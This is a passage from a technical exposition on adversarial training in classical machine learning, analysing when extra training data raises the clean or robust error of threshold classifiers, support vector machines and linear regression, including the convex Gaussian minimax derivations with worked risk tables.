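This agrees with the theorem of Min and colleagues, under which the error is zero at every n for ε below 2μ and rises with each additional sample for ε above 2μ. Their proof omits the factor ½ because they count both points of a touched column as wrong. The error would then tend to 1 instead of ½, but it would still rise.

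The robust risk follows from the same argument. In an untouched column the adversary can push either point across the flat boundary, so both are wrong under attack. In a touched column the favoured point is safe. With N = 10 and ε above 2μ:

| n | standard risk | robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 33% | 67% |
| 20 | 44% | 56% |
| 50 | 49.7% | 50.3% |

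The two risks always add up to 1, so clean accuracy falls by exactly as much as robustness rises. For ε between μ and 2μ, the robust risk falls by the same amounts, but the clean error stays at zero.

The result depends heavily on the tie-break, which happens to favour a perfect classifier. If it favoured boundaries close to height 1, the untrained classifier would label every point negative and misclassify half of them. For ε above 2μ, the error would stay at one half for every n. So the model shows that adversarial training can ruin a classifier that starts out good, but not that data would hurt one that starts at chance accuracy.

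Learning curves can also worsen permanently without an adversary. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) calls this dipping and distinguishes it from the temporary peak near n = d. In their account, dipping requires both a class of models that does not contain the right one and a training objective that differs from the measure on the plot. The two measures usually differ because the error rate is hard to minimise, so people train on a substitute such as the hinge loss. According to *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), many common substitutes are harmless if the class of models is rich enough. The Manhattan model has a rich enough class and trains on the 0-1 loss itself, so the attack is the only remaining mismatch, and it is enough to cause dipping.

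### A threshold between two Gaussian classes

The next experiment keeps the 0-1 loss but returns to the Gaussian mixture, in one dimension with μ = σ = 1. The classifier labels every input above a threshold as positive.

For any threshold, the adversary's best attack is to shift positive examples down by ε and negative examples up by ε. Adversarial training therefore picks the threshold with the fewest errors on these shifted points. Usually an entire interval of thresholds ties, so Min and colleagues tried two rules for choosing one. The first draws a threshold at random from the interval, or takes the outermost shifted point if the interval has no end. The second uses the true distribution to pick the threshold closest to 0, which is the best one on clean data.

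When ε is 0.5 or less, the clean error falls with more data, at least from the third sample on. When ε is between 0.7 and 1.0, the error rises and then falls, and when ε is above 1, it rises.

The shifted classes have means μ − ε and −(μ − ε), which explains the two extremes. If ε is below μ, the classes are closer together but still in the right order, and the threshold converges to 0 with unlimited data. Dobriban and colleagues prove that for two balanced Gaussian classes under an ℓ2 attack weaker than the signal, the best ordinary classifier is also the best robust one. If ε is above μ, the classes swap places, and any threshold near the middle does worse on the shifted points than labeling every point the same. The threshold therefore moves to the edge of the data, and the clean error tends to 50%.

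The hump in between comes from attacks that make the shifted classes overlap almost completely. At ε = μ they coincide, so the shifted inputs carry no information about the labels. As the threshold moves up past the sorted points, each positive point adds a training error and each negative point removes one, so the error count rises and falls like a tally of coin tosses. Such a tally is most likely to reach its lowest value near the beginning or the end, which puts the threshold far from the centre. With a single sample, the threshold sits at that one shifted point, which is usually fairly close to the centre. Under the random rule, the average clean error at ε = μ is 24% for one sample and about 29% for very many, compared with 16% for the best threshold.

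At ε = 0.9 the best threshold gets 46% of the shifted points wrong, compared with 50% for a constant label. It takes a few hundred samples to detect such a small difference reliably. Until then the threshold behaves much as it does at ε = μ, and afterwards the error falls towards 16%. More data can therefore temporarily raise the error rate even when the attack is weaker than the only feature. This rise is real, unlike the one that the published formula produces for the linear loss, because the training rule here minimises the loss exactly.

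The recovery is complete only because the classes are equally common. Dobriban and colleagues show that the attack magnifies any imbalance between the classes. In their example, 20% of the data points are positive, μ = 1 and ε = 0.5. The best threshold is 0.69 on clean data and 1.39 under attack. Using the higher threshold raises the clean error from 11.2% to 13.7%, and no amount of training data removes this increase.

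### A support vector machine

A soft-margin support vector machine is a linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on the squared length of the weights. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m), where the margin m is the score multiplied by the label. Min and colleagues trained one on two Gaussian classes in the plane, under ℓ∞ attacks. The classes had centres at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and unit variance. They do not give the penalty's strength.

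The clean test loss falls with more data at ε = 0.5 but rises at ε = 0.7, even though the attack is still weaker than the signal, which is 1 per coordinate. These results suggest that in more complicated models, even a fairly weak adversary can make more data harmful throughout.

However, the plotted test loss is the hinge loss, which depends on the size of the weights. An example with margin 0.8 has a loss of 0.2. Halving all the weights and the threshold cuts the margin to 0.4 and raises the loss to 0.6 without changing the predicted label.

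A short calculation shows how much this matters. The two coordinates play the same role and the classes mirror each other, so with unlimited data the robust model has two equal weights and a threshold of zero. As long as ε is below 1 these weights are positive, whatever the penalty. That is the best possible classifier for these data, with an error rate of 7.9%. Only the size of the weights depends on ε. Without a penalty the results are:

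| ε | each weight | clean hinge loss | clean error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28 | 0.19 | 7.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 7.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 7.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 7.9% |

At ε = 0.7, the error rate therefore ends at its lowest possible value even if the hinge loss has been rising. The experiment is good evidence that more training data can raise losses other than the linear loss, but it does not show that the support vector machine makes more mistakes.

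### Regression on one variable

Both papers also fitted a line through the origin, y = wx plus noise, where the true slope and the noise variance are both 1. With one input variable, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks are the same. (Javanmard and colleagues solve the many-dimensional ℓ2 case exactly.) The robust slope minimises the average of (|y − wx| + ε|w|)². The plots show the scaled test loss (w − 1)², which is the standard risk minus the noise variance, all divided by the mean of x².

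The inputs are either standard Gaussian or one plus a Poisson variable with mean 5. Min and colleagues find that more training data lowers the test loss when ε is small and raises it when ε is large. The switch happens somewhere between ε = 0.6 and 0.8 for Gaussian inputs, and between 4 and 7 for Poisson inputs. Chen and colleagues report that, for Gaussian inputs, the loss falls with more data when ε is below 0.75 and rises when ε is 1.0. For Poisson inputs, the gap between the robust and the ordinary model shrinks with more data at the values of ε they tried from 1 to 6, and grows at those from 7 to 15.

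For Gaussian inputs, the gap grows with more data even at ε = 0.05, because the ordinary model's error is so large when data is scarce. With one sample, the ordinary slope is y/x, which varies so much for inputs near zero that its expected squared error is infinite. The robust slope is y/x if |x| is at least ε and 0 otherwise, so its error stays finite. The gap at n = 1 is therefore minus infinity, as Chen and colleagues prove; in their simulation it was between −10⁶ and −10⁷.

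One sample in one dimension is the interpolation threshold n = d, where least squares performs worst. The ordinary slope's expected squared error is infinite at n = 1 and n = 2 and equals 1/(n − 2) for larger n, so the gap has to widen as the ordinary model's error falls. At ε = 0.05, the gap ends up at only about 0.002. Poisson inputs are never smaller than 1, so the ordinary model's expected error is finite even at n = 1, and the gap there cannot be negative if the true slope is at least 1 in absolute value.

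Both papers explain the difference between Gaussian and Poisson inputs by how closely the inputs are spaced. Gaussian inputs get closer together as n grows, while distinct Poisson inputs are always at least 1 apart. Chen and colleagues also compare regression to classification with infinitely many classes, where the strength of an attack depends on how far apart the classes are. A fixed ε therefore becomes larger relative to the distance between neighbouring Gaussian inputs as n grows.

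The training objective does not support this idea, because it does not include the distance between inputs. The robust optimum depends only on averages of quantities computed from each example separately, and two of these averages determine where the regime changes.

Without noise, reducing w slightly from the true slope creates residuals proportional to |x| and weakens the attack in proportion to ε. On average, this lowers the adversarial loss once ε exceeds E|x|, which is 0.80 for the Gaussian inputs and 6 for the Poisson ones.

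Now start at w = 0. A small positive slope lowers the squared residuals at a rate of 2E[xy] and adds to the cost of the attack at a rate of 2εE|y|. A slope of zero is therefore best as soon as

ε ≥ E[xy] / E|y|

With the noise included, this is about 0.89 for the Gaussian inputs and 6.8 for the Poisson ones. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding statement for a finite training set with any number of input variables. With one input variable, the paper's threshold is |Σxᵢyᵢ| / Σ|yᵢ|. For a single sample this reduces to |x|, which matches the rule that the robust slope is 0 when |x| is below ε.

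The one-sample rule and the robust optimum together give the scaled test loss at both ends of the learning curve:

| inputs | ε | one sample | unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Gaussian | 1.0 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Poisson + 1 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Poisson + 1 | 7 | 0.62 | 1 |

The direction of change agrees with the experiments in every row. Chen and colleagues remark that ε = 6, the mean of the Poisson inputs, exactly separates the two regimes, but they tried no value between 6 and 7, so their curves fit a threshold of 6.8 equally well. In the Gaussian case, the noise is as large as the signal, so the slope shrinks gradually from the smallest ε and is already 0.52 at ε = 0.5. The test loss therefore cannot fall to zero for ε below 0.75, although Chen and colleagues say it does. Min and colleagues count ε = 0.8 as harmful, but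 the loss there is 0.88 with one sample and 0.77 with unlimited data, so it can rise over only part of the curve.

Past the upper threshold, more data hurts for the same reason as under the linear loss. At ε = 1, a single Gaussian input exceeds ε in absolute value 32% of the time, and a robust model trained on that input alone then has a nonzero slope that is correct on average. As the training set grows, the chance of a nonzero slope shrinks toward zero.

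Two other input distributions show that Poisson inputs withstand stronger attacks because they are larger, not because they are farther apart. If x is always 1 or −1, distinct inputs are 2 apart, yet the robust slope reaches zero at ε = 0.86, almost the same as for Gaussian inputs. If x is spread evenly between 5 and 7, the gaps between inputs shrink toward zero as n grows, but the slope does not reach zero until ε = 6.06.

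## How the exact high-dimensional formulas are derived

With one input variable, a few averages over the training set determine the robust slope. With 1,000 variables and 2,000 samples, the robust weights depend on all two million entries of the data matrix and have no closed formula. The test error is still predictable, because it depends on the weights only through their length and their distance from the true coefficients. The exact results come from calculating these two numbers without finding the weights.

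Javanmard and colleagues did this for linear regression with an ℓ2 adversary, the running example here. The setting is that of the earlier least-squares example, y = β·x + noise with noise of variance 1 and s for the squared length of β, except that the inputs are now Gaussian. (In the paper, s and the noise variance both grow in proportion to d. Dividing every label by √d gives the version used here and leaves ε unchanged.)

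### The adversary's best move

Let v = y − w·x be the residual of a training example. As before, an ℓ2 adversary can shift the score by up to ε‖w‖ in either direction by changing the input along w or against it, so it can move the residual anywhere between v − ε‖w‖ and v + ε‖w‖. The square is largest at the end farther from zero, where the absolute residual has grown by ε‖w‖. The training problem becomes

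minimise over w:  (1/n) Σᵢ ( |vᵢ| + ε‖w‖ )²

Sabelli uses the same interval argument for other losses. If the loss is convex in the score, its maximum over an interval is at one of the endpoints.

Multiplying out the square gives three terms:

mean of v² + 2ε‖w‖ · mean of |v| + ε²‖w‖²

The first term is ordinary least squares and the last is a ridge penalty of strength ε². The middle term also penalises the length of w, but its strength depends on how badly the model fits the training data, so it vanishes when the fit is exact.

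The attack strength ε stays fixed as d grows, while the length of an input grows like √d. At d = 1,000 an input has a length of about 32, so an attack of size 0.5 changes it by less than 2%. The attack still shifts the score by 0.5‖w‖, half the score's standard deviation. In high dimension, an ℓ∞ attack with fixed ε would shift the score by many standard deviations, so its ε has to shrink like 1/√d for inputs of this scale. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) rescales the attack by a power of d that depends on the dual norm, and notes that earlier analyses of robust training did the same.

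### Making the data matrix enter linearly

The remaining steps are easiest to follow for ordinary least squares with n > d and no attack. Here z = w − β is the error of the weights, ξ is the vector of n noise terms, and X is the matrix whose rows are the training inputs. Least squares minimises the length of the residual vector ξ − Xz.

The length of a vector is the largest inner product it can have with any vector u of length at most 1. The training problem is therefore

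min over z, max over ‖u‖ ≤ 1:  u·Xz − u·ξ

This adds a second optimisation, but X now appears only in the product u·Xz, which is linear in X. *The Gaussian Min-Max Theorem in the Presence of Convexity* (Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi, 2014) rewrites the LASSO (least squares with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values) in the same way.

Under attack, the loss depends on the absolute value of each residual, not just on the length of the residual vector. Javanmard and colleagues therefore treat the residuals v₁, …, vₙ as separate variables and enforce v = ξ − Xz with a vector u of Lagrange multipliers, one for each training example. X again appears only in the term u·Xz.

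### The comparison theorem

The convex Gaussian minimax theorem replaces this primary problem with a simpler auxiliary one. In the table, ψ(z, u) contains all the terms that do not involve X. The vectors g and h are independent standard Gaussian vectors with n and d entries, respectively.

| | primary problem | auxiliary problem |
|---|---|---|
| general form | min over z, max over u: u·Xz + ψ(z, u) | min over z, max over u: ‖z‖ g·u + ‖u‖ h·z + ψ(z, u) |
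| least squares | min over z, max over ‖u‖ ≤ 1: u·Xz − u·ξ | min over z, max over ‖u‖ ≤ 1: ‖z‖ g·u + ‖u‖ h·z − u·ξ |
| random numbers besides the noise | n × d | n + d |

With n = 2,000 and d = 1,000, the auxiliary problem has 3,000 of these random numbers instead of two million.

Half of the theorem goes back to an inequality that Gordon proved in the 1980s. For any number c,

P( primary value < c ) ≤ 2 P( auxiliary value ≤ c )

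If the auxiliary value almost certainly exceeds c, so does the primary value. This lower bound holds without convexity, but the primary value could still be much larger than the auxiliary one.

Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi add the other direction, building on work by Stojnic. Their theorem assumes that

- the entries of X are independent standard Gaussians;
- z and u range over closed, bounded and convex sets;
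- ψ is continuous, convex in z and concave in u.

Then for every number μ and every t > 0,

P( |primary value − μ| > t ) ≤ 2 P( |auxiliary value − μ| ≥ t )

If the auxiliary value concentrates around μ, so does the primary value. The proof uses convexity to swap the minimum and maximum in the primary problem without changing its value. Reversing the sign of the swapped problem returns it to the primary form, with z and u exchanged. Gordon's inequality then gives a lower bound on minus the primary value, and therefore an upper bound on the primary value.

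Both inequalities hold for every n and d, but they concern only the minimum value, not the minimiser. Another part of the theorem covers the minimiser in the limit of large dimensions. Suppose the auxiliary problem's minimum value and the length of its minimiser both converge to constants, and the auxiliary objective is clearly higher at any z of a different length. Then the primary problem's minimiser has the same limiting length. This length gives the test error because z is the error of the trained weights.

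In the regression example, nothing in the training problem bounds z or u, so Javanmard and colleagues satisfy the boundedness condition by adding bounds large enough not to affect the solution. The convexity condition holds because (|v| + ε‖w‖)² is jointly convex in v and w.

### From vectors to one number: least squares in full

In the auxiliary problem for least squares, let r be the length of z and b the length of u, which is at most 1. For a given z, the best direction for u is along rg − ξ, which leaves

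b ( ‖rg − ξ‖ + h·z )

Each entry of rg − ξ is Gaussian with variance r² + 1, so for large n the length of this vector is close to √n · √(r² + 1). For a given r, the best direction for z is opposite to h, which makes h·z equal to −r‖h‖, or about −r√d. When n > d the bracket is positive whatever r is, so b = 1. The two-million-entry problem has become

min over r ≥ 0:  √n · √(r² + 1) − r√d

The first term is the length of the residual vector for an error z chosen without looking at the training data. The second is how much training can shorten that vector by fitting the direction of z to that data. A larger r allows more of this overfitting but also increases the first term.

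Setting the derivative to zero gives r² = d/(n − d), or 1/(a − 1) with a = n/d. A fresh residual has variance 1 + r², so the standard risk is

1 + 1/(a − 1)

This is the formula for a > 1 that Hastie and colleagues obtained from random matrix theory. As a second check, the minimum value equals √(n − d), the length of a least-squares residual vector with n − d degrees of freedom. For n = 2,000 and d = 1,000, the mean squared residual is 0.5 on the training data and 2 on fresh data.

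When n < d, the bracket reaches zero once r is large enough, and it stays there if z points in a suitable direction. These are the exact fits, which have different errors, so the minimum no longer determines r. Taking the shortest w, as before, requires splitting the error into two parts. Let z consist of −cβ, which shrinks the true coefficients by a fraction c, and a part of length q in the direction opposite to h, which is almost perpendicular to β. Then

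error:  r² = c²s + q²

length of the weights:  ‖w‖² = (1 − c)²s + q²

The fit is exact when √n · √(r² + 1) = q√d. The shortest w that satisfies this has c = 1 − a, and substituting this value gives r² = s(1 − a) + a/(1 − a). Adding the noise variance of 1 gives the other half of the least-squares formula.

In *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions*, Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi (2016) carry out the reduction for a wide range of convex losses and penalties. The result is a minimax problem in four scalars, whose solution includes r. Setting the derivatives of the objective to zero gives four equations in four unknowns. They found that iterating these equations converged in practice, but had no proof that it always would. For ridge regression, the equations have a closed-form solution.

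### What the attack adds

With an attack, c and q still determine the error and the length of the weights, but the length of the residual vector alone no longer determines the loss. The auxiliary problem now starts with n independent Gaussian numbers of variance r² + 1, which are the residuals the model would have on fresh examples. Training can move this list by a Euclidean distance of at most q√d. The problem is to choose the new residuals v, together with c and q, to minimise the average of (|v| + ε‖w‖)².

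Without an attack, the best use of this distance is to shrink every residual by the same factor. The attack term adds a penalty on absolute residuals, which sets residuals below a cutoff to exactly zero and moves the others toward zero by a fixed amount before shrinking them. A robust model therefore fits some of its training points exactly even when there are more samples than dimensions.

Javanmard and colleagues write the problem in terms of five scalars. The first three are the error r, the length of u, and the length of another dual vector, introduced to handle how the loss depends on the weights. The last two let them replace lengths with squared lengths, which are easier to minimise. The objective is convex in the two scalars to minimise and concave in the other three, and the solution is unique, so a computer can find it quickly. With an attack, the theorem covers every n/d. Without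 an attack, it requires n > d, because otherwise many weight vectors fit the data exactly.

The length of w is not one of the five scalars, but it follows from their solution. The cutoff for residuals is proportional to ε‖w‖, with a factor that the scalars determine, so knowing the cutoff gives ‖w‖. Both risks then follow, because a fresh residual is Gaussian with variance 1 + r², and its mean absolute value is √(2/π) times its standard deviation:

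standard risk = 1 + r²

robust risk = 1 + r² + ε²‖w‖² + 2√(2/π) ε‖w‖ √(1 + r²)

The ε in the second formula is the strength of the attack at test time, which need not be the same as in training. Solving the scalar problem for n/d = 2, s = 1 and attacks of size 0.5 gives

| | ordinary model | robust model |
|---|---|---|
| squared error r² | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| length of w (true length 1) | 1.41 | 0.78 |
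| training points fitted exactly | none | 8% |
| standard risk | 2.00 | 1.42 |
| robust risk | 4.10 | 2.31 |

At this sample ratio, the robust model is better even on clean inputs. The ordinary weight vector is too long because it has fitted noise, and adversarial training shortens it. Ridge regression with the best penalty has a standard risk of 1.41 here. Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi prove that no estimator can do better when the true coefficients are Gaussian, so this attack is a nearly ideal penalty here.

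The same steps work for classification. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi apply them to two Gaussian classes with general covariance matrices, convex decreasing losses and attacks in any ℓp norm. The adversary's problem again has a closed form, but the solution also depends on the weights' alignment with the class mean and their dual norm, as well as their Euclidean length. For Gaussian inputs whose labels come from a true linear classifier, *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* credits Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) with a system of nonlinear equations that describes the robust model at fixed n/d.

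### What "exact" covers

The formulas are limits in which n and d go to infinity together. The comparison theorem holds at every size, but replacing ‖h‖ by √d, and the similar steps for the other random vectors, introduces an approximation error that vanishes only in the limit. This approximation error can be calculated for ordinary least squares with Gaussian inputs, where the expected squared error is exactly d/(n − d − 1) for n > d + 1. The limiting formula gives d/(n − d). At d = 1,000 and n = 2,000, the two values differ by 0.1%. At the same d and n = 1,010, the exact value is 111 and the limiting formula gives 100. The formula is therefore least accurate near the interpolation threshold, where the expected squared error is largest.

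Simulations at moderate sizes agree well with the limits. Javanmard and colleagues trained robust models by gradient descent with d = 1,000, and both measured risks lie close to the predicted curves. Their simulated curves for standard risk against attack strength and n/d are averages over 100 random datasets, so they are a better test of the predicted mean than of how much a single dataset can deviate from it. For other convex estimators, Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi found good agreement in a few hundred dimensions, and sometimes in only a few tens.

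Because the derivation requires convexity, it doesn't cover neural networks in which all the layers are trained. It still applies to random-features models, since only their last layer is trained, but this takes an extra argument to justify replacing the nonlinear features with Gaussian ones.

The Gaussian assumption is harder to judge. In one of the 2016 simulations, with absolute-value loss and a penalty on absolute weights, the formula stayed accurate when the entries of the data matrix were random signs instead of Gaussians. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) lists two main cases in which replacing non-Gaussian inputs with Gaussian ones of the same mean and covariance is known to give the right test error: when the loss is squared error, and when the score of a fresh input is approximately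 Gaussian.

They also give an example in which the replacement fails. The inputs have 30 independent coordinates with two-peaked distributions, there are 50 samples, and the loss is a weighted mixture of squared and absolute error. The Gaussian prediction is accurate with squared error alone, even though the scores are not Gaussian, but it no longer matches the simulations once absolute error is added.

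This matters for adversarial training because its loss is also a mixture of squared and absolute error, as the three terms above show, so robust regression lacks the protection that squared loss gives ordinary regression. The formulas for robust regression should still hold for non-Gaussian inputs if the score adds up many small, nearly independent contributions, since such a sum is close to Gaussian. They are less trustworthy if a few non-Gaussian coordinates carry most of the signal. Yaakoubi and colleagues propose a version of the comparison theorem for such data, but it rests on a conjecture.

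According to Yaakoubi and colleagues, random matrix theory, approximate message passing and the minimax theorem lead to essentially the same equations when the inputs are Gaussian. Approximate message passing is an iterative algorithm whose error at each step follows a simple scalar recursion in high dimension. *Asymptotics of Ridge Regression in Convolutional Models* (2021) uses it for ridge regression. With a suitable setting, the algorithm converges to the ridge solution, and the fixed point of the scalar recursion gives the mean squared error in closed form.

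All of these results describe the exact minimiser of the training loss, regardless of the algorithm used to find it. Sabelli instead analyses stochastic gradient descent that uses each sample once, with the number of steps proportional to d. As d grows, the risk during training converges to the solution of a system of differential equations. For least squares under an ℓ2 attack, the risk evolves like that of ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty and a learning rate that both adapt during training, up to constants that do not depend on d. If the process converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression problem whose penalty is the limit of the adaptive one. This analysis describes a different model from the one Javanmard and colleagues study, because the algorithm never returns to earlier samples to fit them more closely.

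## Linear regression under ℓ2 attacks: how the clean error depends on samples, dimension and attack strength

In linear regression under an ℓ2 attack, more data can hurt in all three senses. It can widen the gap to the ordinary model, raise the standard risk, and, over a limited range of sample sizes, raise even the robust risk. Which of these happen depends on n/d and the attack strength ε, and solving the scalar problem that Javanmard and colleagues derived gives the point where each begins.

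The examples keep the earlier setting with signal strength s = 1, so a model that always predicts zero has a standard risk of 2, and the true coefficient vector β has a standard risk of 1.

### Unlimited data: shrunken copies of the true coefficients

By the formulas above, both risks rise with the distance r between the weights w and β, and the robust risk also rises with the length ‖w‖. Among weight vectors of a given length, the one that points along β is closest to β, so it minimizes both risks. The best trade-offs between the two risks therefore have the form w = kβ with k between 0 and 1, which gives r² = s(1 − k)² and ‖w‖ = k√s.

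Javanmard and colleagues obtain the same family by minimising a weighted sum of the two risks and varying the weight. From any point on the resulting trade-off curve, no change in w lowers one risk without raising the other, so no training method can beat the curve, however much data it has. For ε = 0.5 the curve runs from the first row of this table to the last.

| fraction k of β kept | standard risk | robust risk, ε = 0.5 |
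|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.7 | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| 0.6 | 1.16 | 1.77 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |

The last row is the robust optimum. It scales the true vector by about 0.52, which raises the standard risk from 1.00 to 1.23 and lowers the robust risk from 2.05 to 1.76. Shrinking the vector further would raise both risks. Scaling by k = 0.8 achieves about two thirds of this reduction in robust risk and raises the standard risk by only 0.04.

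A stronger attack shrinks the robust optimum more. It becomes the zero vector once

ε ≥ √(π/2) · √( s/(1 + s) )

which is about 0.89 for s = 1. Beyond that point the best defence is to ignore the input.

Javanmard and colleagues prove that adversarial training with unlimited data reaches every point of the curve. One equation in their proof is wrong. It implies that training at ε = 0.5 ends at k = 0.42, but with unlimited data the training loss equals the robust risk, which is smallest at k = 0.52. The theorem still holds, because each k between 0.52 and 1 minimizes the robust risk for some training ε between 0 and 0.5.

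Label noise causes the trade-off at weak attacks. Even the true coefficients leave residuals when labels are noisy, and the attack adds a penalty proportional to ‖w‖ times the average absolute residual. Shortening w slightly reduces this penalty in proportion to the shrinkage, while the standard risk rises only with the square of the shrinkage. Some shrinkage therefore lowers the adversarial risk at any ε above zero.

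Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, studied the problem without label noise and found no trade-off for weak attacks. For independent inputs of variance 1, the true vector β minimises both risks as long as ε is at most √(2/π), or about 0.80, which is the mean absolute value of a Gaussian input and also appeared in the one-variable regression. As ε rises from 0.80 to 1.25, the robust optimum shrinks from β to zero, and at ε = 1 it is exactly β/2. Their remark that label noise has no influence on the learned model with unlimited data is true of gradient descent on clean data, but noise does change the robust optimum if the adversary's loss compares predictions with noisy labels. At ε = 0.5, for example, the robust optimum has k = 1 without noise and k = 0.52 with it.

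### Learning curves at three attack strengths

The next table gives the standard risk in the proportional limit, computed by solving the scalar problem at each n/d. The first row is for the model that predicts zero.

| n/d | ordinary model | trained at ε = 0.5 | trained at ε = 0.7 | trained at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.06 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.40 | 2.19 | 1.90 |
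| 1 | infinite | 1.88 | 1.67 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.42 | 1.46 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.45 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.48 | 2 |
| unlimited | 1 | 1.23 | 1.54 | 2 |

With fewer samples than dimensions, the attack lowers the standard risk or leaves it almost unchanged, and the improvement is steepest just below n = d. Above n = d, Javanmard and colleagues give the initial effect of a weak attack. For s = 1, a small ε changes the standard risk by about

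−2√(2/π) · (n/d) / (n/d − 1)² · ε

The coefficient of ε is −175 at n/d = 1.1, −3.2 at n/d = 2 and −0.2 at n/d = 10. A weak enough attack therefore still helps slightly at n/d = 10, but the standard risk stops falling at about ε = 0.15 and then climbs. They explain this by the usual trade-off in penalised regression, in which shrinking w reduces the error from fitting noise but adds a systematic error. With ten samples per dimension, there is little error from fitting noise to remove.

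At ε = 0.5, the ordinary model's standard risk drops below the robust model's at about n/d = 4.5. Past about n/d = 5.3, it is below 1.23, the robust model's limit with unlimited data, so adversarial training at this strength cannot catch up. The difference in risk (robust minus ordinary) is −0.58 at n/d = 2, 0.14 at n/d = 10 and 0.23 in the limit. The difference increases even though both models improve throughout this range.

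At ε = 0.7, extra data raises the robust model's clean error from 1.45 with four samples per dimension to 1.48 with ten and 1.54 with unlimited data. This attack strength is well below 0.89, where the robust optimum becomes zero, so extra data can raise the clean error permanently even when the robust optimum still uses the input.

### When more data erases the model

At ε = 1, extra training data hurts more. The standard risk is lowest, at roughly 1.65, when there are about as many samples as dimensions. It rises to 2 at n/d = 7.3 and stays there because the trained weights are exactly zero from that point on.

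The zero-slope condition from one-variable regression gives the point at which this happens. With many input variables, zero weights are the best choice if

ε ≥ ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖ / Σ|yᵢ|

In high dimension the numerator has two parts. The signal contributes a vector nβ, and chance correlations between the labels and the d input coordinates contribute a nearly perpendicular vector of squared length nd(1 + s). The denominator is close to n√(2/π)√(1 + s). The trained model is therefore zero when

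ε ≥ √(π/2) · √( s/(1 + s) + d/n )

For s = 1, the training attack required to leave no usable model is 1.53 at n/d = 1, 1.25 at n/d = 2, 0.97 at n/d = 10 and 0.89 with unlimited data. An attack of 1 therefore leaves a usable model at n/d = 2 but not at n/d = 10 or with unlimited data.

Part of this comes from the chance correlations in the term d/n. They let a nonzero w fit the training set better, and some of that w points along β, which helps on clean inputs. The rest comes from the training residuals. With few samples the model fits its training points closely, and because the attack penalty is proportional to the average absolute residual, a close fit reduces the penalty on a long w. The average absolute training residual is about 0.69 at n = d, compared with 1.07 at n/d = 4 and 1.13 for a model that predicts zero. The component of w along β falls from 29% of the true length at n = d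 to 18% at n/d = 2 and about 8% at n/d = 4.

After its early peak, the robust risk at ε = 1 falls from about 2.85 at n = d to 2.27 at n/d = 2 and 2.07 at n/d = 4, and then to 2. The clean error rises meanwhile because the model is getting closer to the robust optimum, as in the Gaussian mixture with an attack stronger than the signal.

### The peak moves to fewer samples

The rise at small n/d comes instead from the double-descent peak of least squares, which the attack lowers and shifts. Javanmard and colleagues plot the standard risk against d/n. For small ε the peak is near d/n = 1, and as ε increases it moves to larger d/n. Their plot is about model size, but the limiting risk depends on n and d only through their ratio, so reading the plot from right to left shows the effect of adding samples with d fixed. Extra data raises the standard risk as n approaches the peak, and a stronger attack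 moves the peak to a smaller n.

| training attack ε | n/d at the peak | standard risk at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.5, the first 600 samples raise the standard risk from 2 to about 2.5, and later ones lower it. At ε = 1 the risk barely exceeds 2, so there is hardly any peak.

Javanmard and colleagues describe this as a shift of the interpolation threshold, although the threshold in the strict sense stays at n = d, because a linear model can fit the training set exactly up to that point for any ε. With the attack, training stops producing an exact fit at a smaller n.

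A result by Ribeiro and colleagues, from the paper that supplied the zero-slope condition in the one-variable case, explains why. They proved that with more dimensions than samples, a weak enough attack has no effect on the trained model. Adversarial training then gives the shortest w that fits every label, which is also the ordinary model. The condition for an ℓ2 attack follows from the training loss. The shortest exact fit is a weighted sum of the training inputs, w = Σαᵢxᵢ, and it remains the best choice as long as

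ε ≤ ‖w‖ / ( n · max|αᵢ| )

If ε is larger, giving up the exact fit on the example with the largest weight lowers the adversarial training loss, because it allows a shorter w, which reduces the attack's effect on all n examples.

Each αᵢ is approximately the error that a model trained on the other examples would make on example i, divided by d − n. With d = 1,000 and n = 100, the weights are small, and in a typical dataset an attack of up to about 1 changes nothing. With n = 900 the divisor is only 100 and the errors are larger, so the limit falls to about 0.03. As data accumulate, the robust model therefore follows the ordinary model's curve upward, leaves it when the limit drops to around ε, and peaks at a lower value. (In the proportional limit, a few extreme examples always break the condition, but the model still fits nearly all the others exactly.)

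The peak also appears in the robust risk, which adversarial training is meant to lower. For training and test attacks of 0.5, the robust risk is 2 for the zero model, about 3.1 at n/d = 0.25 and 4.4 at n/d = 0.6. It then falls to 3.3 at n = d and 2.3 at n/d = 2, and drops below 2 only at about four samples per dimension. With less data, a model that ignores its input withstands the attack better than the adversarially trained one. The rise must be temporary because the trained model converges to the robust optimum as data grows.

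### A stronger training attack can compensate for scarce data

Javanmard and colleagues fix the test attack strength at 0.5, vary the training attack strength and plot the pairs of standard and robust risk. Each value of n/d gives one curve, and the curves approach the infinite-data trade-off curve as n/d grows.

Each cell of the following table gives the standard risk and then the robust risk at a test attack of 0.5.

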